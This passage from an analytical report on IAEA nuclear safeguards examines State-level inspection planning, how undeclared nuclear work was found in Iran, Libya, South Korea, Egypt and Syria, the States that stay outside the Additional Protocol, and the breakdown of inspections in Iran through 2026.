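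The regime also shortens the Agency's list of tasks. Until the Agency has drawn the broader conclusion for a State, it plans work each year on every technical objective for every plausible path. The IAEA explained in 2013 that once it has drawn that conclusion, it can select some paths and objectives each year, while giving priority to material that the State could use directly in a bomb.

Checking spent fuel less often is sensible, but it relies on the Agency being right that the State has no secret reprocessing plant. If the Agency is wrong, it is also checking the fuel too seldom, which makes diversion easier. Random visits reduce this danger, as does the yearly review, provided the group does not simply repeat the previous year's reasoning.

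### The dispute of 2012–2014

By 2012 the Agency was planning to extend State-level approaches to all States with comprehensive agreements. That September the General Conference asked for a report explaining the concept. Russia, the leading critic, feared that a Secretariat with more freedom to decide how much to inspect each State would make subjective or political choices, and that intelligence from a few governments would influence them. Some other governments worried that the Agency would use the concept to claim the protocol's powers in States that had not accepted the protocol.

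These fears had some basis. Under the Criteria, similar plants got similar inspections everywhere, so a government could compare its treatment with a neighbour's. State-level approaches are internal documents, and two neighbours with identical reactors may have different ones for reasons neither can fully check.

The Secretariat's first answer, the eleven-page GOV/2013/38 of August 2013, stated that the Agency did not rate States or take political considerations into account. The Board took note of it in September, but some members wanted more detail. After six technical meetings with member States, the Secretariat produced the much longer GOV/2014/41 in August 2014.

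The IAEA said that the concept created no new legal rights or obligations and was not a way to obtain the protocol's information or access without a protocol. INFCIRC/153 itself supports some difference in how States are treated. Under it, the Agency is to concentrate on material that a State could readily use in weapons, and to consider the number and type of a State's plants when planning routine inspections.

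The Secretariat answered the charge of subjectivity with a closed list of six "State-specific factors". They are the type of agreement and the conclusion drawn, the State's nuclear plants and technical abilities, the quality of its own accounting system, the measures the Agency can use there, the State's cooperation, and the Agency's experience in the country. The Secretariat also promised to consult a State before changing inspections there. The Criteria would remain the main basis for work at declared plants in States without the broader conclusion.

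Anyone with the records could check most of these factors. Even cooperation is largely a matter of fact, such as whether reports arrive on time and inspectors get their visas. But it also includes how responsive a State is to the Agency's questions. A government may refuse to answer because it has something to hide or because it honestly believes the Agency has no right to ask, and the list includes no criteria for distinguishing the two. States must also trust the Secretariat to keep its promise to check intelligence carefully, since they cannot watch it do so.

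The Secretariat had the better case on fairness, because treating every State as if it could make a bomb equally fast was also a choice, and it used inspectors' time on paths to a weapon that some States could not complete for many years. But the critics were right to ask in 2014 how the Agency would ensure that two evaluation groups treated similar States alike. The documents described procedures and reviews, but no common scale for comparing one State's paths with another's.

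### Whether standard targets settle it

The method revised in 2024 provides such a scale. Groups now use the same model plants, time categories and coverage goals, and the IAEA reports that the results are consistent and reproducible. The best evidence for this would be a trial in which two groups analysed the same State separately, but the Agency has not published one. Experts from 13 States, including Russia and Brazil, helped the Secretariat define the model plants, although lending experts does not commit a government to the policy.

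Applying standard rules still requires technical judgements, which other experts can challenge. In Norland, somebody has to decide whether the hot cell can process 1 kg of fuel a day or 2 kg, and whether the country's engineers could build a centrifuge. Standardisation also means that one mistake can affect every State at once. If the model plants leave out something important, as specialists overlooked electromagnetic separation before 1991, every group will miss it.

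The more serious limit is that the targets apply only to planning inspections. The group still has to decide whether an intelligence report is credible, whether a State's explanation is good enough and whether the group itself has searched enough to draw the broader conclusion. Political bias would do the most damage in those decisions. They also affect planning, because a State's coverage goals depend partly on the conclusion the Agency has drawn about it.

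By mid-2025 the Agency had used the revised method for 45 States, all of which had the broader conclusion. These are the States it has the least reason to accuse, so they cannot show how the method would work for a State under suspicion. The IAEA reported in 2024 that it had State-level approaches of some kind for 135 States with comprehensive agreements. Those 135 held 97% of the safeguarded material in all States with such agreements. Only 25 of them had no Additional Protocol, and all 25 had so little nuclear material that a special protocol suspended most usual procedures. States with substantial plants and no Additional Protocol therefore still had no State-level approach. The Agency is adapting the revised method for these States, and its use there will be a better test of Russia's objection.

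The revised method has had little effect on the number of inspections. According to the IAEA, the expected yearly average of verification activities in the field stayed the same or fell for almost all of the 45 States and rose slightly for a few. The Agency published no figures for individual States. The result is consistent with the Secretariat's promise in 2014 not to shift effort from one group of States to another. It is weaker evidence that the amount of inspection is right, because the Agency had to stay within existing resources and considered cost when it set the targets.

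## What undeclared work has been found since 1997, and how

Since the Board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997, serious undeclared nuclear work has come to light in Iran, Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria. The work ranged from producing less than a gram of plutonium to building a complete reactor, and these cases are the main evidence on how well the reformed system finds what States hide. North Korea also worked on enrichment in secret during these years, but its case is a poor test of the reforms because the country had never let the IAEA finish checking its first declaration and expelled the inspectors in December 2002.

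### Iran's enrichment programme

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. American analysts then used commercial satellite images to identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant. Some later accounts trace the group's information to Israeli intelligence.

The unfinished plant was not clearly a breach, because Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 only in 2003 and the old version did not yet require it to describe the plant. Inspectors uncovered the breaches by asking how Iran had developed its centrifuges. By November 2003 the Agency had established that Iran had been working on centrifuges since 1985 and on laser enrichment since 1991, and that it had imported uranium without reporting it. The particles from the Kalaye Electric workshop had helped to discredit Iran's first account.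 The centrifuge work had stayed hidden for 17 years, although inspectors visited Iran regularly, and Iran had no Additional Protocol during that time.

Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005 but did not report it to the Security Council until the following February. Goldschmidt argues that this delay was harmful. In November 2003 Iran had neither a working plant to make uranium hexafluoride nor working centrifuges at Natanz, and he thinks the Board would probably have reported Iran then if the Council had already adopted a standard procedure for such cases. His claim is hard to test because several governments also wanted time to negotiate.

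Iran was meanwhile preparing a second enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, trace it to the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons programme of the early 2000s. They write that the project continued in secret after 2003, that Western intelligence discovered it several years later, and that Iran placed it under safeguards only after its exposure in 2009. On this account, the project overlapped with the two years when Iran was applying the protocol. The Agency was not the first to find the plant, although no State was under closer scrutiny at the time.

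### Libya

Libya's secret work began in the early 1980s and lasted about 20 years. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* (2004) described it as a clandestine programme of uranium conversion and enrichment. Libya had bought uranium hexafluoride, centrifuges and drawings of a nuclear weapon from the Khan network, but had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges.

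Inspectors had been visiting Libya's declared research centre at Tajoura throughout this time. Secret diplomacy ended the programme. Libyan officials approached the British government in March 2003, and in October Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes, and the Agency learned of the nuclear one only then.

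Inspectors confirmed the undeclared work quickly because Libya wanted them to. Officials showed them the equipment, handed over documents and let them interview staff. The Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004 but reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", as Goldschmidt recounts, and commended its cooperation. The Council imposed no penalty. Libya also signed an Additional Protocol that March.

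Export reports would probably not have caught the Khan network even if Libya had joined the protocol early. The network's suppliers worked from Pakistan, Dubai and a workshop in Malaysia, and they disguised what they were shipping.

### South Korea

South Korea's case involved tiny amounts of material, but it is the best example of the Agency finding undeclared work on its own. The details come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

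In 1981 scientists put a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium into a research reactor in Seoul for 82 days. They dissolved it in the spring of 1982 and separated some of the plutonium. South Korea's accounts for 31 May 1982 still listed the assembly as being in the reactor, and the next year the country wrote it off as unirradiated. The assembly had held about 0.7 g of plutonium, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity and far too little for an accounting check to detect.

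In November 1997, swipes from the reactor's hot cells turned up two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium. The technique was new, and the Agency treated the result with caution. It did not consult South Korea until December 1999, and South Korea admitted nothing. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. In March 2004 South Korea acknowledged the experiment, which had taken place 22 years earlier.

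In December 2002 and again in April 2003, the IAEA asked to visit a laser laboratory at Daejeon, and South Korea refused both times. South Korea's Additional Protocol entered into force in February 2004, and inspectors visited the laboratory the next month. But South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration, and it still maintained that the laser programme had used no nuclear material.

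That declaration, on 23 August 2004, contradicted the denial. In early 2000, scientists had used lasers to produce 200 mg of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2% and a peak of 77%. Inspectors then learned of at least ten related experiments going back to 1993. They also learned that South Korea had made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s, and they uncovered some of this conversion work only through their own checks. An enquiry based on published information led South Korea to disclose a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979–81, which had raised the uranium-235 content only to 0.72%.

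South Korea's government said it had discovered the laser enrichment in June 2004, while preparing its declaration under the Additional Protocol. It may also have expected inspectors to find traces as soon as they could take samples. Either way, the protocol made it riskier to keep the work secret. Signing it had not deterred the scientists, who enriched the uranium in the winter and spring after South Korea signed in June 1999.

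South Korea said that the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge, and that only the head of their institute had authorised the laser work. The Board closed its discussion in November 2004 without finding non-compliance, though its Chair called the failure to report a matter of serious concern (IAEA, 2004). The quantities were small and South Korea was by then cooperating. But it had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in secret, so the mild outcome was partly due to the Board's trust in its government.

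### Egypt

According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, Agency staff first noticed undeclared work in Egypt in documents published by current and former Egyptian nuclear officials. They raised it with Egypt in September 2004. Inspectors then established that Egyptian scientists had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium between 1990 and 2003, and that Egypt held uranium it had not reported. Egypt had no Additional Protocol and still has none. It attributed the omissions to "differing interpretations" of its obligations and said that all its work was peaceful.

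The scientists had published their results, which gives some support to Egypt's explanation, since people running a weapons programme rarely do so. The Board made no finding of non-compliance. Egypt had told the Agency in 2004 that its atomic energy authority lacked the power to control all nuclear work in the country. A presidential decree strengthened the authority's powers in 2006, and Egyptian regulators then searched the whole country and found more undocumented items.

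In 2007 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt. The Agency did not tell the Board promptly, and the Carnegie Endowment (2009) called the delay disturbing because similar particles in Iran had led inspectors to undeclared enrichment work. Carnegie also criticised the Secretariat for leaving Egypt's admission that its controls were weak out of the 2005 report. By 2009 the Agency had judged Egypt's statements consistent with its own findings and had no outstanding questions, according to Trade Arabia's *Enriched uranium traces found in Egypt*.

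### Syria's reactor

Syria started building a reactor near Dair Alzour in about 2001, with North Korean help according to American intelligence. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, before it started up. Syria then demolished the ruins and put another building on the site. The Agency heard about the reactor only in April 2008, from the United States. Inspectors visited that June and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused to let them return or see three other places that seemed to be connected.

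Syria had no Additional Protocol. It maintained that the building had been a conventional military base. In 2011 the Agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, as Ynet's *UN finds uranium traces at Syria nuclear site destroyed by Israel* reports. The Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

The case then made no progress for more than a decade. In 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, inspectors took samples at the three related places and found a significant number of processed natural uranium particles at one of them. Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board in September 2025 that some of the particles were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). This conversion is a step towards making reactor fuel. The government that replaced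 Assad had promised full access, but it told the Agency it had no information that could explain the particles, according to the news site SpaceWar.

On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the Agency about a site it had not previously disclosed. Inspectors found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026). About 55 tonnes were in finished fuel rods. The other 18 tonnes were scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which the United States believes Syria copied, holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria probably had enough fuel rods for a full first load.

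In late August inspectors also returned to Dair Alzour, where excavation had uncovered cooling equipment. The Agency confirmed that the equipment was consistent with a nuclear reactor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and closed its investigation 19 years after the bombing.

For all those years, the Agency did not know where the fuel was, though Israel may have. Ynet reports that Israeli forces bombed the entrances to a secret Syrian nuclear store in late 2024 to keep people out, but Ynet could not confirm that this was the same place. Stored fuel of this kind is hard to detect because natural uranium metal gives off little radiation and a closed store has none of the traffic and power lines of a working plant. Samples from a related site correctly pointed to fuel production but did not lead inspectors to the fuel.

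### Iran's four undeclared locations

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of Iran's archive on its past nuclear weapons work. Israel shared the material with the Agency, and in September Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly named a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, as a store of nuclear equipment. From early November the Agency saw scraping and landscaping at the site in commercial satellite images. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found several kinds of uranium particles, including low-enriched ones.

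The Agency wanted to visit two more places, which it calls Varamin and Marivan. It had a right to ask because Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from January 2016 to February 2021. Iran refused from January 2020, arguing that the requests relied on Israeli fabrications and reopened matters the Board had closed in 2015. It agreed to the visits in August, two months after the Board called on it to cooperate. Inspectors found processed uranium at both places. The Agency did not revisit the fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004.

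The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) sets out what the Agency thinks happened at several undeclared sites. Varamin was a pilot plant that processed uranium ore between 1999 and 2003 and made small amounts of uranium hexafluoride. At Lavisan-Shian, workers drilled flakes from a disc of uranium metal. At Marivan, Iran ran explosive experiments to prepare for the use of neutron detectors. Albright and colleagues explain that the flakes were for a neutron source that would start the chain reaction in a bomb, and that Iran was planning a full test with harmless uranium in place of the core. Iran later moved equipment from Varamin to Turquzabad in shipping containers. The Agency believes that some of the containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown place.

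In May 2025 the Agency concluded that three of the locations were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). In June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. In its resolution, quoted in Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*, the Board acknowledged that the Agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the undeclared material, mixed it with declared stocks or still had it.

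Iran rejected the findings in a reply circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It called the documents forgeries from an enemy that had murdered Iranian scientists, and said that sabotage probably explained the particles. It also said that Varamin had produced sodium sulphate and that a tenant at Turquzabad had altered the ground at the landlord's request.

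One important piece of evidence for undeclared work in Iran came from ordinary material accounting. In 2022 Iran dissolved old waste and metal from 1990s experiments at its Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, and the Agency measured the uranium. It later concluded that the waste had contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003–04, by more than measurement error could explain. Albright and colleagues report that the Agency links this gap to about 10 kg of undeclared metal, some of which went to Lavisan-Shian. Saboteurs could scatter uranium dust in an open yard, but that would not create a shortage in a twenty-year-old balance. Iran denies that there was a shortage and says the material had been under Agency seal since 2003, but the missing uranium could have been removed before the seals went on.

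### Who found the work first

The table counts the years from the start of the work to the first lead. Several starting dates are approximate.

| Case | Hidden for | Additional Protocol | First lead | Confirmation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, enrichment | 17 years (1985–2002) | None | Opposition group | Inspections, particles, admissions | Non-compliance 2005, UN sanctions |
| Libya, enrichment | About 20 years (to 2003) | None | Secret talks, seized shipment | Libya's own disclosure | Programme dismantled |
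| South Korea, plutonium | 15 years (1982–1997) | None until 2004 | Agency's swipes | More swipes, admission in 2004 | Closed 2004 |
| South Korea, lasers | 9 years (1993–2002) | None until 2004 | Agency's requests to visit | First declaration under the protocol | Closed 2004 |
| Egypt, experiments | About 14 years (1990–2004) | None | Papers read by the Agency | Inspections, admissions | No open questions by 2009 |
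| Syria, reactor | About 6 years (2001–2007) | None | Foreign intelligence | Particles, then a new government | Non-compliance 2011, closed 2026 |
| Iran, four locations | About 21 years (1997–2018) | Applied 2003–06 and 2016–21 | Israeli intelligence | Particles, images, accounting | Non-compliance 2025, material missing |

The Agency found the laboratory experiments, but others found the large programmes and had the first lead in all four cases in which a State was building a reactor or an enrichment plant, or working on a bomb. Some clues had surfaced earlier. For instance, Albright's institute drew attention to the levelling of Lavisan-Shian in 2004, when it published satellite images of it. Inspectors who visited that year found the ground too thoroughly cleared to sample.

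The location of the work explains much of this. South Korean and Egyptian scientists worked at known institutes, where inspectors could take swipe samples from hot cells and colleagues might publish a paper. Iran, Libya and Syria did their important work at other sites. Intelligence services also concentrate on the governments they fear. More rights for inspectors would not have changed this much because, as DFAT points out, stronger rights of access are unlikely to make up for a lack of information about a particular place.

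The Agency did much better at confirming reports of undeclared work. An opposition group's press conference and papers stolen by a foreign government were both open to doubt, and the forged Niger documents show that such material can be false. Particles from inspectors' samples gave other governments evidence they could examine without having to trust Israel or the United States. But confirmation was fast only where the State cooperated. In Syria, it came 18 years after the American briefing and depended in the end on a change of government.

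DFAT also noted in 2009 that the major violations since 1997 had all occurred in States without a protocol. That is still broadly true, but the warehouse at Turquzabad in Iran is an exception. Albright and colleagues report that Iran kept nuclear material or related equipment there from 2009 to 2018. Iran was applying the protocol for more than two and a half of those years, and the Agency learned of the warehouse from Israel. The Agency had not drawn the broader conclusion for Iran, so it had not vouched that Iran had no such store. No State appears to have had a secret programme exposed while the broader conclusion applied to it.

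### What the known cases leave out

The cases found since 1997 may not include all undeclared work. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the US Congress's auditors, cites safeguards experts who warned that a determined country could still conceal a weapons programme. A small centrifuge plant is the most likely facility to go undetected. DFAT considers such undeclared plants very difficult to detect in a State that already has the technology and can copy it.

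The list may also omit cases the Agency knows about. The public did not learn of the Egyptian particles for about two years, and the Secretariat may have resolved other doubts without publishing them. If so, the Agency has been the first to detect undeclared work more often than the list shows, but outsiders cannot check this.

The long delays in the table, too, are partly due to the old system, because most of the work started before inspectors took swipe samples or analysts bought satellite images. The Syrian reactor is the clearest exception, since Syria began it after both the protocol and sampling existed. But Syria had not accepted the protocol, and inspectors had no reason to swipe the site.

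Deterrence leaves even less evidence, because a government that drops a plan for fear of being caught has no reason to announce it. Iran may come close to an example. It closed Varamin and ended the Amad Plan in late 2003, when inspectors were asking hard questions, but it may also have been reacting to the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq that year over supposed weapons programmes. Albright and colleagues also think that Iran's weapons work continued on a smaller scale and was better disguised, so the inspections may have changed how Iran did the work more than what it was trying to achieve.

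#### Why States with little to hide join

States choose whether to accept the protocol, and the choice is easier for a State with nothing to hide. Suppose that 10 of 100 States have secret programmes. Of the 90 honest States, 80 join, while only 2 of the other 10 do. Even if the protocol neither deters nor detects anything, the shares with a secret programme would be:

members: 2 / 82 ≈ 2.4%

non-members: 8 / 18 ≈ 44%

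These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a clean record among members is weak evidence that the protocol works. Staying out of the protocol is not good evidence of guilt either, since 10 of the 18 non-members in the example are honest.

No published statistical study appears to have separated the protocol's effect on secret nuclear work from this selection. Such a study could count only the programmes that somebody has found, and a protocol that works should initially help to find more of them. In South Korea, joining the protocol exposed a hidden breach, which a naive comparison would count against the protocol.

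A better design would use differences in when the protocol took effect that were unrelated to secrecy. For most European Union members, for example, it took effect on the same day in April 2004, because it had to wait until all of them had completed their procedures. But too few violations are known in those States for a before-and-after comparison to reveal much. With only five States in the table, even an excellent design could not measure a modest effect.

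### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that, before the Agency looks, a State has a 5% chance of having undeclared work. The Agency detects such work with probability p and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that undeclared work remains = 0.05 × (1 − p) / (0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.95)

At p = 50%, this is 0.025 / 0.975, or about 2.6%, so a clean result cuts the risk by about half. At p = 90%, it is 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.5%, a cut of about nine-tenths. These inputs are only illustrative. With a starting chance of 30%, as one might assume for a State with a record of concealment, a clean result at p = 50% would still leave a risk of nearly 18%.

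Repeated clean results keep lowering the risk only if each new search could find what earlier ones missed. Five clean years, each with an independent 50% chance of detection, would reduce the original 5% risk to about 0.16%. Suppose instead that the Agency is certain to find half of all secret programmes and can never find the other half. The chance of detection in the first year is still 50%, and a clean result reduces the risk to 2.6%, but further clean years do not reduce it any more. A programme in a place that nobody has thought to examine is closer to the second case.

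Nobody knows the value of p, because nobody knows how many programmes the Agency has missed. The four large programmes that others exposed give a crude indication. With an independent 50% chance of finding each one first, the Agency would have missed all four only 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of the time, so its real chance of finding such programmes first was probably below half. But four cases are very few, and two are from the same country. The cases also mostly predate the new tools and come from States that were outside the protocol for most of the time, so they give little idea of p for a State that has applied the protocol for 20 years.

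Governments could learn more about how well inspectors detect undeclared work by hiding something on purpose. A volunteer State might set up a mock workshop, contaminate it with a harmless but distinctive mixture of isotopes, place a few suspicious orders and tell the Agency only that the exercise had begun. The exercise would probably overstate how well inspectors would do in a real case, since they would know there was something to find and the host would not risk sanctions or war if caught.

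## States outside the protocol and States that stop cooperating

Inspectors have the Additional Protocol's rights only in States that have accepted it, and a State can later refuse to honour those rights. The IAEA reviews every State's position in its yearly Safeguards Implementation Report, and the Board discussed the report for 2025 in June 2026. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Agency drew the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, for 75 States. It was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol. The IAEA counted 191 States with a safeguards agreement in force at the end of June 2025, of which 144 also had a protocol and 47 did not.

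| Agreements in force, mid-2025 | States | The most the Agency could conclude for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol | 138 | All material peaceful in 75 States, declared material only in 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement, no protocol | 45 | Declared material only |
| Nuclear-weapon States and India, with protocols of their own | 6 | Only the material and plants under safeguards |
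| Israel and Pakistan, no protocol | 2 | Only the items under safeguards |

Guinea and Somalia brought both agreements into force in 2026. The number of States with the broader conclusion is 75, the same as the IAEA reported for 2024, so it has stopped growing, at least for now.

A State among the 63 is not necessarily under suspicion. Ukraine has a protocol and cooperates, but the Agency could not verify some of the material Ukraine had declared, for reasons outside Ukraine's control. The Agency therefore withheld the broader conclusion again, although it found no sign of a weapons programme in Ukraine.

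### Why some governments stay out

Most of the 45 States with a comprehensive agreement and no protocol have little nuclear material. The exceptions include Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran. Belarus signed a protocol in 2005 and Algeria in 2018, but neither has brought it into force, and Belarus now has two power reactors. In 2024 States with State-level approaches held 97% of the safeguarded material under comprehensive agreements, so the States with substantial plants and no protocol held at most about 3%. Small holdings do not rule out a secret programme, since Libya and Syria held even less when they started theirs.

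Brazil enriches uranium at Resende and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it screened its centrifuges from inspectors to protect their design, and it worries that the protocol would expose more of its technology. Australia, which has a protocol, is also planning nuclear-powered submarines and is negotiating special safeguards arrangements for them, according to *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. A submarine programme is therefore compatible with the protocol, although Australia has fewer secrets to protect because it will not make its own reactor fuel.

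Brazil and Argentina also argue that they already have an extra layer of verification. Since 1991 their joint agency, ABACC, has sent each country's inspectors to the other's plants. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a normal condition for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but accepted a regional accounting system such as ABACC as a substitute for the time being. Under ABACC, two former rivals have good reason to watch each other's declared material, but the IAEA does not gain access to undeclared workshops, which is the main thing the protocol adds.

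Egypt objects to accepting more duties while Israel, widely believed to have nuclear weapons, remains outside the NPT. Some governments also fear that information given to the Agency will reach their enemies.

The most general complaint is that the protocol is unfair. Non-nuclear-weapon States have to accept every measure in the model protocol, while each nuclear-weapon State chose which to accept. The American protocol has a national security exclusion, and the Chinese one gives inspectors no access. Brazil's 2008 National Defence Strategy therefore ruled out any further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon States had made progress towards disarmament.

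The technical case for treating the nuclear-weapon States differently does not address the complaint about burden. A Brazilian company making centrifuge parts would have to open its factory if the Agency had a question about it, while a Chinese competitor would not. The nuclear-weapon States could remove that difference for their civilian industry without opening any weapons plant, and their refusal gives the holdouts an argument against joining. Even if the difference were removed, the holdouts might still not join, because Egypt's objection would remain.

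The European Union calls a comprehensive safeguards agreement together with an additional protocol "the current verification standard", but a State can still refuse the protocol. The NPT review conferences, held every five years, could at least put political pressure on States outside the protocol, but they work by consensus. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) records that the latest conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as had the previous two.

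### Small quantities protocols

A "small quantities protocol" has almost the opposite effect to an Additional Protocol, because it suspends most of the procedures in the comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Agency has offered it since the 1970s to States with very little nuclear material. The aim was to avoid the expense of sending inspectors to a country whose only uranium might be in hospital equipment.

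Under the original text, a State qualified if it had no nuclear material in a plant and held less than the amounts it could have exempted from safeguards, such as 10 tonnes of natural uranium. It did not have to send the Agency an initial report on its material, and the Agency could not carry out any inspections, even special ones. The State had to report imports and exports, and describe a new plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The Agency therefore had to rely on the State's own claim that it qualified, and a State could legally come within six months of running a reactor before it had to tell the Agency about it.

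The Board revised the standard text of the small quantities protocol in 2005. Under the new text, a State loses its eligibility once it decides to build a nuclear plant, and it must tell the Agency of that decision. It must also send the initial report, and inspectors regain the right to visit. The Board could not change existing agreements on its own, so each State had to accept the new text.

Saudi Arabia shows why the delay mattered. It kept the old text of its small quantities protocol until the end of 2024 while building its first research reactor in Riyadh, so for years the Agency had no right to check the reactor's design during construction. It then gave up the small quantities protocol and came under the full procedures of its comprehensive agreement, but it still has no Additional Protocol.

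At the end of 2024, 15 States were still using the old text, according to the IAEA. A few more amended theirs in 2025. The Agency used to draw a conclusion for these States each year but has stopped, because it has no initial report from them and no right to verify one. A conclusion that a State's declared material remained in peaceful use means little if the State has never had to declare any. Most of these States have no nuclear industry, so the change probably makes no difference to the risk of a bomb, but it makes the Agency's other conclusions more credible.

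### Iran from 2021 to the strikes

Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. In December 2020, days after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's weapons programme, Iran's parliament ordered the government to stop applying the protocol. The government did so on 23 February 2021, and also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires early reporting of new nuclear facilities. The IAEA reports that it has received no updated declarations and made no complementary access visits since then.

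Inspectors continued to visit Iran's declared enrichment plants because its comprehensive safeguards agreement still required it, but they lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. At first, cameras there kept recording under a temporary arrangement, with Iran holding the recordings until the 2015 nuclear deal was revived. The deal was never revived, and in June 2022, when the Board censured Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras. In September 2023 it also barred several of the Agency's most experienced inspectors, using every State's right to reject individuals.

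The Agency has lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record, from seals, cameras and visits, of where material or equipment has been since inspectors last measured it. How much a gap matters depends on whether inspectors can check the total afterwards. If Iran presents all its uranium, they can weigh it and compare the result with the last verified figure. They have no such figure for centrifuges, because they do not know how many Iran has made since February 2021, so they could not tell whether Iran had more than it showed them.

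On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

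### Cairo and the war of 2026

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections would resume. Its text is not public, as Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025), but the agreement covered all of Iran's declared plants, including the bombed ones. Iran also agreed to report on the damaged plants and the material in them.

Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile started the procedure that restored UN sanctions on Iran at the end of September, and Iranian officials declared the Cairo agreement void. Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement by mid-November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day.

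Grossi told the Board in March 2026 that Iran had continued to let inspectors into plants that the June attacks had not affected (IAEA, 2026). In February the Agency also sought information about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had never seen. It offered to examine the plant's design at the offices of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran if Iran did not want inspectors on the site. Ten days later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and all inspections stopped.

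Inspectors returned on 1 June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The only inspection that followed was another visit to Bushehr in September. In its report of 13 November the Agency called the missing information a matter of serious proliferation concern. The Agency was also "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

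### Ten bombs' worth of uranium

The Agency estimates that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium when the bombing began in June 2025. The most important part was 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the Agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from operating records. No other non-nuclear-weapon State in the NPT has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to this level.

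The formulas for enriching natural uranium also show how little work remains. Suppose a plant enriches the 60% uranium to 90% and leaves tails at 5%. One significant quantity then requires:

feed = 27.8 × (0.90 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 43 kg

work = 27.8 × V(0.90) + 15.2 × V(0.05) − 43 × V(0.60) ≈ 86 SWU

The stock is therefore enough for about ten significant quantities, each needing less than 2% of the 5,400 SWU required when starting from natural uranium. A plant with the output that Iraq planned for its 1,000 centrifuges could do the enrichment for one significant quantity in about 16 days. A hidden hall with a tenth as many of the same machines would take a little over five months. These figures exclude losses, plant start-up time, and the time needed to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon.

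The uranium and the unknown number of centrifuges are more worrying together than separately. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. But if Iran still had the uranium, a small replacement plant would be enough, and it could use centrifuges that inspectors had never counted. The Agency traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month. By late November 2026, the Agency had not checked this stock for more than 17 months.

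### Iran's legal argument

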